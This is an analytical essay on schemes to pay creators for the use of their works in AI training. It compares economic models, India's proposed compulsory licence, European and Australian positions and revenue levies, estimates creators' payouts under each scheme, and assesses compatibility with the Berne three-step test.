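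The choice of attribution method is also open to abuse. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. A publisher, a label and a developer could each present a different calculation. A payment scheme would need an independent body to choose the method in advance, and that choice could redirect large sums. The owners of the works can also own the measuring tool. Warner, for example, bought Sureel, which supplies attribution software to STIM's licensees.

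In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) call attribution for language models "still largely unsolved". They add that it requires openness about training data, which commercial services do not offer. For the next few years, a scheme that pays for training will probably have to divide most of its money by simpler rules, such as sales, library loans or equal payments.

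### Why a strong right may earn little

Peukert worries that creators would charge too much in a licensing market. Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani worry in *Market Design for AI* (2026) that creators would earn too little, even if the law gave them full control over training and bargaining cost nothing.

Their reason is that creators' works overlap. In the example above, a company that already has Ana's work gains only $20 from adding Ben's, which would be worth $40 on its own. The company can use the same argument with Ana by pointing to Ben's work. Each creator who sells makes the others' work less valuable to the buyer, so the price falls and creators put less effort into their work. In the model, the quality of the AI's output ends up at exactly half the level that would be best for society.

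The two models' results differ mainly because creators have different bargaining power in each. In Peukert's model, creators bargain as a group and split the gain evenly with AI companies. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, a single AI company sets the price and each creator can only accept it, which is closer to the position of most individual authors. Peukert's model is closer to a market where developers cannot avoid dealing with a collecting society. Each model may describe part of the market, since large publishers have signed deals worth tens of millions of dollars a year and most authors have signed none.

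The low price also harms original work more than conventional work. Society would benefit from original creators putting in a lot of effort, because nobody else supplies what they do, but the AI company's price leads them to cut the quality of their work by almost half. Conventional creators hardly change the quality of their work, because it is so alike that extra effort would add little.

The figure of exactly half depends on a simplified market in which all creators are alike. The model also assumes that creators cannot sell directly to the public, so it predicts they would earn nothing if training were free. In practice, authors can sell to readers, and many write without expecting much money.

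### A society that pays for originality

To keep prices up, Farboodi and colleagues propose an intermediary similar to ASCAP that sells everyone's work together and sets a minimum price. AI companies would pay a high fixed fee for access and a low fee for each extra amount of data, so that they would still have reason to train on a lot of it. The intermediary would then divide the money by this rule:

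**payment = (1 − tax) × usage revenue + weight × originality score × production cost**

With a 10 per cent tax and a weight of 0.2, a genre novelist with $1,000 in usage revenue and an originality score of zero would receive $900. A poet with $100 in usage revenue, a score of 0.5 and production costs of $1,000 would receive $90 plus a bonus of $100. European copying levies already support some less popular work through cultural funds, which choose projects instead of scoring everyone.

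The bonus would be hard to administer because somebody would have to score originality, and creators would have a reason to exaggerate their costs. Farboodi and colleagues avoid both problems by assuming that the intermediary knows everything about its members, and they describe the design as preliminary.

They consider who should control the bonus. If every member had one vote, the conventional majority might abolish it to increase their own payments, so the authors also consider giving more votes to creators with unusual work. ASCAP instead gives members more votes as their royalties rise. A society that started with ASCAP's voting rules would probably struggle to introduce an originality bonus later.

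Shapley values and influence functions divide the value of works that already exist, so they do not address this problem. A later version of the paper, *Market Design for AI* (2026), makes this distinction and instead studies what people choose to produce. A fair division of the value of existing books can still give authors little reason to write new ones.

### The missing publishers and labels

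None of these models calculates how creators and their publishers or labels would divide the money. Peukert cites research showing that publishers take a large share of copyright income, but the equation for the pool allocates everything after overhead to creators, with no deduction for publishers or labels, unmatched works or recoupment.

Splitting payments between creators and their publishers or labels would change the results considerably. If publishers and labels kept half of the pool and spent none of it on new works, AI companies would have to pay about $4.9 billion a year, not $2.4 billion, for creators to receive the same $2.2 billion. By Peukert's equations, the royalty would rise from about 51 to 68 per cent of AI revenue, and users would lose roughly another $2.5 billion. The real effect would be smaller because publishers spend some of their income on advances and editing. A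 law that reserved a share for authors could still lower the royalty needed to keep them writing.

Farboodi and colleagues say in a footnote that they set aside conflicts between creators and a private intermediary. Wührl and colleagues do treat creators, publishers and platforms as separate groups with conflicting interests, and suggest that these groups negotiate over what attribution should achieve in each field. But Wührl and colleagues don't estimate what anyone would be paid.

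The models also can't show whether most of the money would go to a few star creators, as it does in streaming, because Peukert treats creators as a single group and Luo and colleagues divide them into only two groups.

The split matters most when AI also takes a creator's customers. In the model by Luo and colleagues, the weaker creator accepts the loss of her sales because she receives the AI payments. If a label owned her work, it would decide whether to stay on the platform and would collect the payments. If she still owed the label an advance, it could accept the same deal, and she would lose her sales and receive no cash.

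## One billion dollars under each proposed scheme

The economic models and most of the schemes that governments are considering leave out the split between creators and their publishers or labels. Those schemes do specify in detail who must pay and whether a rights holder can refuse.

### India's compulsory licence

India has the most detailed plan. *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper from its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), would let developers train on any copyrighted work to which they have lawful access, and rights holders could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a percentage of their gross global revenue from the AI systems trained on those works.

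A developer would owe no royalty while training a system, but would pay every year once the system began to earn money. Companies already selling trained systems would also have to pay. A government committee would set the percentage and review it every three years, and anyone affected could challenge it in court. DPIIT gives no figure, but it cites an Indian case in which FM radio stations had to pay 2 per cent of their advertising revenue for music.

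If 20 countries each charged a developer 5 per cent of its global revenue, the developer would owe all of its revenue. Countries could avoid this by charging only on revenue from their own customers.

The royalties would go to a new nonprofit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT). CRCAT would divide the money among classes of work, such as text, music and film, according to how much of each the developer reported using. One society for each class would then pay the owners who had registered their works. Owners wouldn't have to join the society, but those who never registered would get nothing.

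DPIIT does not say how an author and her publisher would share a payment. Any copyright owner could register a work, so a publisher that owned a book's copyright could presumably collect the money and pay the author whatever her contract promised. DPIIT says that performers, and authors whose works are used in films and recordings, would be entitled to royalties, but it sets no percentages.

Each society's members would choose its formula by simple majority. The society could pay the same for every registered work or more for successful ones. In DPIIT's example, a society scores works mainly on web traffic and past licensing, then gives 60 per cent of the money to a high-value group, 30 per cent to a middle group and 10 per cent to the rest. Non-members could collect royalties under these formulas but apparently couldn't vote on them.

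India has four registered copyright societies, which cover sound recordings, films, songs and scripts. None covers ordinary books, news or photographs, although another nonprofit with enough members could represent those works. If a class of work had no society, CRCAT would hold the money owed to that class for three years and then move it to a welfare fund, which could pay for shared studios, equipment and training, among other things. Much of the money from language models could therefore go to the fund unless writers and publishers organised in time.

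Publishers could also earn money outside the scheme in two ways. Developers would still have to pay for access to paywalled material, so a publisher could raise its access price and share that income under its own contracts. It could also license material directly to developers. DPIIT would reduce the royalty in proportion to the share of training data that was "proprietary", which appears to include material bought under private agreements, so a developer that licensed half its data directly might pay CRCAT half the usual rate. As with American digital radio, the scheme's split would not apply to money paid outside it.

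Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, had seats on the committee and dissented. It wants the law to allow commercial training without payment, unless the owner of a public web page opts out in a machine-readable form. Owners of material that isn't public could restrict training through contracts. The majority replied that small creators often don't know how to opt out and can't check whether developers comply.

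The plan has since lost momentum. On 24 July 2026, the Delhi High Court refused to issue a temporary order against OpenAI in a suit by the news agency ANI. The judge, Amit Bansal, took the provisional view that OpenAI's training did not infringe copyright. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports that Bansal thought language models would be economically unviable if developers needed licences from many sources. That is a better argument against separate deals than against DPIIT's single licence. But if a final ruling also found no infringement, developers would owe nothing unless India changed its law.

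The committee had promised a second paper, on works made with AI, by February 2026, but had still not prepared it as of October, according to the Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

### Europe, Australia and Britain

In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026). The resolution calls for voluntary collective licences in each sector. Rights holders could refuse to take part and could set their own price. Parliament also opposes giving developers a global training licence for a flat-rate payment, a position that would probably rule out a plan like India's.

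For the press, Parliament suggests that a society could be presumed to represent everyone in the sector unless they chose to license individually, much as under an extended collective licence. This would help small newspapers that never join a society, but journalists would still depend on their publishers or on the society's rules. The resolution repeatedly calls for fair payment to creators and other rights holders but does not set each group's share.

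In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission promises to explore new measures to make licensing easier. It is also reviewing the 2019 copyright directive. It has not committed to a payment scheme or to a way of dividing the payments.

An Australian parliamentary committee also supported consent in November 2026. APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* welcomes the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work. Control lets a songwriter refuse a bad offer, but it doesn't determine how she and her publisher would split the payment from a good one. If she has already signed her rights away, the publisher may control them.

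When DPIIT compared national rules in 2025, British law allowed text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. The British government had proposed extending this to commercial use unless owners reserved their rights. Like the EU's exception, the proposal would create no fund to divide, and only owners who opted out and found a buyer would earn anything. British authors have one advantage if developers buy the Copyright Licensing Agency's voluntary licence, because a separate society pays authors their share.

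### A levy on AI services

Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, would charge companies for selling generative AI instead of for training it. *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (Senftleben 2023) proposes a levy to do this. Collecting societies would manage the money and put it into social and cultural funds for human authors.

Under this plan, developers would not have to observe opt-outs, list their training sources or pay before training. They would pay when they brought a product to market. *Win-Win* (Senftleben, 2025) argues that requiring payment before training is likely to hold back AI development. A levy on sales would also treat foreign and European companies alike, because any company offering a service in the EU would pay it, wherever it had trained its models.

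Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes the levy as a lump sum for AI output that could replace human work. Senftleben bases it partly on the older idea of a "paying public domain", under which people pay a fee to use works no longer in copyright and the money supports living authors. The payment would therefore not depend on proof that a developer had copied any particular person's work.

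The legal scholar Josef Drexl has proposed a similar levy. According to the Max Planck Society's *How journalism can survive in the age of AI*, Drexl would also pay creators whose works no developer had used for training, because they too face competition from AI. The American musicians' union justified its concert fund in the 1940s with much the same reasoning.

For journalism, Drexl suggests a separate charge on citizens, similar to Germany's broadcasting fee. Each year voters would choose which press publishers received the money. To qualify, a publisher would have to meet quality standards and spend a minimum share of its publishing costs on paying journalists. The scheme would give publishers a reason not to replace reporters with AI, though it would not pay reporters directly.

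### From $1 billion to the creators' total

The table assumes that developers pay $1 billion under each scheme and applies the formula for creators' receipts to a low and a high case. Each calculation includes the money left after administration, the share matched to an owner, the creator's split and the share left after recoupment. The table omits any step that takes nothing and adds a step for the levy's social fund.

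| Scheme | Case | Calculation, in $ millions | Creators receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct deals | Low | 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.75 | $75 million |
| Direct deals | High | 1,000 × 0.50 | $500 million |
| Voluntary collective licence | Low | 1,000 × 0.70 × 0.879 × 0.10 × 0.75 | $46 million |
| Voluntary collective licence | High | 1,000 × 0.919 × 0.50 | $460 million |
| Statutory licence, split in law, direct payment | Low | 1,000 × 0.859 × 0.809 × 0.50 | $347 million |
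| Statutory licence, split in law, direct payment | High | 1,000 × 0.937 × 0.932 × ⅔ | $582 million |
| Levy, a quarter to a social fund | Low | 1,000 × 0.859 × 0.75 × 0.809 × 0.50 | $261 million, plus $215 million in the fund |
| Levy, a quarter to a social fund | High | 1,000 × 0.937 × 0.75 × 0.932 × ⅔ | $437 million, plus $234 million in the fund |

For direct deals, the low case uses an ordinary 10 per cent book royalty and assumes that publishers keep 25 per cent of it to recover advances. That share is a guess, because no published accounts give it. The high case uses HarperCollins's terms, under which authors get half the fee in cash. The true minimum is zero, which is what Reddit's users received.

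The voluntary licence has a wide range because some societies pay creators directly and others pay publishers. The high case combines PRS's costs of 8.1 per cent with an equal split paid directly to creators, and assumes that the society knows who owns all its members' works. The low case assumes costs of 30 per cent, the top of the range reported for collecting societies. It also assumes that 87.9 per cent of the money reaches an owner, as with American song royalties for 2021, and that publishers pay authors on the same terms as in the low case for direct deals.

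For the statutory licence, the low case uses GEMA's costs of 14.1 per cent, the 80.9 per cent of 2025 song royalties that the Mechanical Licensing Collective had paid out by March 2026, and the half that American law reserves for performers on digital radio. The high case uses SoundExchange's costs of 6.3 per cent, the 93.2 per cent of eligible books that owners claimed in the Anthropic settlement, and the German minimum of two-thirds for authors. Neither case deducts anything for recoupment, because the scheme pays creators directly.

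The estimate for the levy uses the same inputs, but a quarter first goes to a social fund, as in France. Creators would then receive 26 to 44 per cent of the pool as individual payments. French creators received an estimated 26 to 41 per cent, which suggests that the inputs are reasonable, although they are partly based on French practice.

An author with HarperCollins's terms would receive more from that direct deal than under the low case for a statutory licence. But that low case still pays creators more than four times as much as the low case for direct deals.

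Creators as a group would receive between $475 million and $671 million from the levy, counting both individual payments and the social fund. This is more than under the statutory licence with the same inputs, because publishers take no share of the fund and nobody has to match its money to particular works. The total slightly overstates what creators would receive, since a festival grant also pays for venues, technicians and publicity.

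If all the money went into funds for authors, as Senftleben suggests it could, between $859 million and $937 million would remain after the same running costs. Senftleben argues that such funds can ensure the money reaches individual creators directly. But the funds could also spend it on buildings and staff, so the rules for grants would matter as much as the size of the funds.

India's plan does not fit any one row because it leaves open the split between authors and publishers. These estimates assume it has the same costs and matching rates as the statutory licence. Authors would get $52 million in the low case, where publishers collect the money and pay them 10 per cent, less a quarter for recoupment. They would get $582 million in the high case, where the law gives them two-thirds and they are paid directly. Most of this elevenfold difference comes from the split, for which DPIIT has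 not written a rule.

### What one creator would receive

The next table gives the payment per person if a million creators share each total, either equally or weighted by use. For weighted payments, it assumes that the top 1 per cent take 54 per cent of the money, as the top 1 per cent of French songwriters did with the copying levy. It leaves out the social fund.

| Scheme | Equal payment | Weighted: top 1%, each | Weighted: everyone else, each |
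|---|---|---|---|
| Direct deals | $75–$500 | $4,050–$27,000 | $35–$232 |
| Voluntary collective licence | $46–$460 | $2,490–$24,800 | $21–$214 |
| Statutory licence | $347–$582 | $18,800–$31,400 | $161–$271 |
| Levy | $261–$437 | $14,100–$23,600 | $121–$203 |

Weighting by use would cut payments to the bottom 99 per cent of creators by more than half. In the low case for the statutory licence, for example, they would each get $161 instead of $347. A rule closer to the one for French book authors, where the top 1 per cent get 11 per cent of the total, would pay $312 to each of them and about $3,800 to each creator in the top 1 per cent.

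Direct deals would be less fair than these averages suggest. No publisher shares its fee with another publisher's authors, so the money would go to far fewer people. If the deals covered 100,000 creators, they would receive an average of $750 to $5,000 each, and everyone else would get nothing. An established author at a large publisher could therefore reasonably prefer direct deals, even if creators as a group received less.

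If a scheme covered the whole web and had 10 million payees, the statutory licence would pay each between $35 and $58. If finding each payee cost $33, the cost expected per book in the Anthropic settlement, finding them all would cost $330 million, far more than the statutory licence's administrative deduction in either case. The scheme would probably need a minimum payment or a limit on who qualified.

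### The inputs that move the result most

Changing one input at a time shows the effect of each most clearly. The baseline scheme spends 10 per cent on administration, matches 87.9 per cent of the remaining money to owners, gives creators half of the matched money and allows no recoupment. It pays creators $396 million of the $1 billion.

| Input | Range tested | Creators' total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
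| Creator's split | 10% to two-thirds | $79 million to $527 million | $448 million |
| Administrative deduction | 30% to 5% | $308 million to $418 million | $110 million |
| Share kept for recoupment (assumed) | 25% to none | $297 million to $396 million | $99 million |
| Share matched to an owner | 80.9% to 93.2% | $364 million to $419 million | $55 million |

The split matters about four times as much as administration, although critics of collecting societies often focus on their costs. This is partly because the reported terms vary widely, from an ordinary royalty to a share guaranteed by law. Smaller advances could still offset part of what authors gain from a better split.

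Matching payments to owners could matter far more for web text than it does for songs and registered books. If a scheme could match only 10 per cent of the money, the typical claim rate in American class actions, creators would get $45 million. Sharing the unmatched money among the owners who had been found would raise the total to $450 million, but the people who wrote the other 90 per cent of the material would still get nothing.

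All these figures assume a $1 billion pool, but the royalty rate could affect how much creators receive more than any of the deductions do. Developers would need $50 billion in revenue to produce that pool at the 2 per cent rate that Indian radio stations paid. The same revenue would produce $15 billion at the 30 per cent rate that GEMA asks from music generators. Creators would then receive $1.5 billion from a tenth of the pool, three times as much as from half of a $1 billion pool. However, GEMA's rate is only an asking price, and a high rate would reduce how much people used AI.

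### What developers keep

If training is free, developers and their customers keep the $1 billion. In Peukert's model, nearly all of the saving goes to users, though a developer with few competitors could keep more of it. Society as a whole still does better in that model under a modest statutory licence than under free training.

DPIIT quotes the economist Bertin Martens, who argues that payment for training would only give copyright holders a windfall. A study for the record industry counters that AI music competes with the people whose recordings trained it, and that developers will need new recordings. Peukert's model shows why Martens has the better argument about existing works and the industry has the better one about future works. India's scheme would pay for both, excluding only works that did not exist when the developer trained the system.

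DPIIT writes in one passage that creators would receive payment once a system "generates profits", but its formula applies the royalty to gross revenue, so a company that was losing money would also have to pay. If costs and prices stayed the same, a royalty of 2 per cent of revenue would take 5 per cent of the profit of a company with a 40 per cent margin and 40 per cent of the profit of one with a 5 per cent margin.

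A developer that gives its model away might owe nothing, even if the model brings customers to another of its products. DPIIT tries to cover part of this gap by making companies that buy or license an AI system pay royalties on their own income from it. It doesn't explain how much of a search engine's revenue, for example, would count as coming from AI.

### Whether licence costs protect incumbents

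Licensing could make it harder for new companies to compete with the largest developers. The big companies have already collected huge amounts of text and can afford lawyers to negotiate for more. DPIIT cites the argument that they could also use their existing models to generate training data for the next ones. A new company would have to pay for the same material or rely on older, less representative works that it could use without legal risk.

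A fixed price would burden small developers more than large ones. A $20 million training licence would cost a developer that earns $20 billion a year 0.1 per cent of its annual revenue, but would cost a start-up that earns $10 million twice its annual revenue. Under a 2 per cent royalty, the large developer would pay $400 million and the start-up $200,000. The start-up would also owe nothing until it had revenue.

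India's plan would reduce the incumbents' advantage further by charging companies for systems they had already trained. Without that rule, a company that trained its models before the law changed could avoid a cost that every new competitor would have to pay.

A revenue royalty would still leave some barriers for small companies. India's IT ministry wanted to exempt companies below a minimum revenue. The rest of the committee refused, arguing that a small company would pay only a small royalty. But even a company that owed $200 would have to report its training data and work out which revenue counted. An exemption would save start-ups that trouble at little cost to creators, as long as large companies couldn't avoid payment by moving their AI business into small subsidiaries.

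The discount for proprietary data could also favour incumbents. A platform that owned a large archive might pay a much lower rate than a start-up that depended on the open web. DPIIT would leave the formula to the committee that sets the rates. If that committee measured data by volume, developers could lower the royalties they owe by training on large amounts of their own cheap material.

DPIIT worries that collecting societies would use their bargaining power to demand excessive prices, which would hurt small companies most. The few named buyers in music, Songfox and Klangio, are small companies, but a society could still set a price that keeps other start-ups out. That risk is a good reason to let a court or public body review the price, but not to reject collective licensing.

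### Consent and the three-step test

Under India's licence, a novelist who objected to AI could not keep her published books out of training, and a payment would not address her objection. Even authors willing to sell would lose the chance to refuse a low offer.

International law also limits how far a country can go. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, lets countries allow copying without the author's consent only if a law meets three conditions:

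- It covers certain special cases.
- The copying doesn't conflict with normal exploitation of the work.
- The copying doesn't unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests.

Lawyers call this the three-step test. EU law contains the same test, and the European Parliament insists that any exception for AI must pass it.

A compulsory licence for all commercial training could fail the Berne Convention's test for copyright exceptions. A rule that covers nearly every published work and every developer is hard to describe as a special case. Publishers and labels already sell training licences, so they can argue that such sales are part of the normal exploitation of their works. The Convention expressly allows countries to replace consent with payment for recording songs and for broadcasting, but it has no similar clause for AI. The long history of the American licence for songs therefore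 offers limited support for a training licence.

Supporters of compulsory licences reply that a country can take away the right to refuse without taking away the right to payment. Geiger (2025) cites a 1971 decision by Germany's Constitutional Court on the use of copyrighted works in schoolbooks. The court held that removing the author's power to prohibit the use was enough to meet the public's interest in access, so that interest did not justify giving schoolbook publishers the works for free.

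This reply is strongest on the third condition, because a fair payment reduces the harm to the author. The conference that added the test to the convention in 1967 gave the example of photocopying in industry, which a country might allow if companies paid for it. But the conference treated conflict with normal exploitation as a separate question to be settled first, and payment is not enough if the copying does conflict.

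Whether there is a conflict may depend on the kind of work. News Corp has a market for training licences and would lose some control over its prices under a compulsory licence. Most bloggers and small publishers have no such market, so a compulsory licence would give them income they could not otherwise get. A law that let owners opt out and make their own deals would be easier to defend, but it would remove many of the most valuable works from the scheme, along with some of the money.

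An exception that allows training without payment has to pass the same test and offers authors less, though the EU's exception lets them opt out. Senftleben's levy would allow free training but collect payment from AI sales, so its defence would be much the same as that of a compulsory licence. A court would still have to accept that money in a social fund made up for harm to authors who might never receive any of it.

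India's plan to pay only for registered works could also conflict with the Berne Convention, which does not let countries make foreign authors complete formalities before they can exercise their rights. DPIIT could answer that no society can pay people it can't identify. That would justify asking an author to register before she collects her money, but it is a weaker reason for giving her share to others if she registers late.
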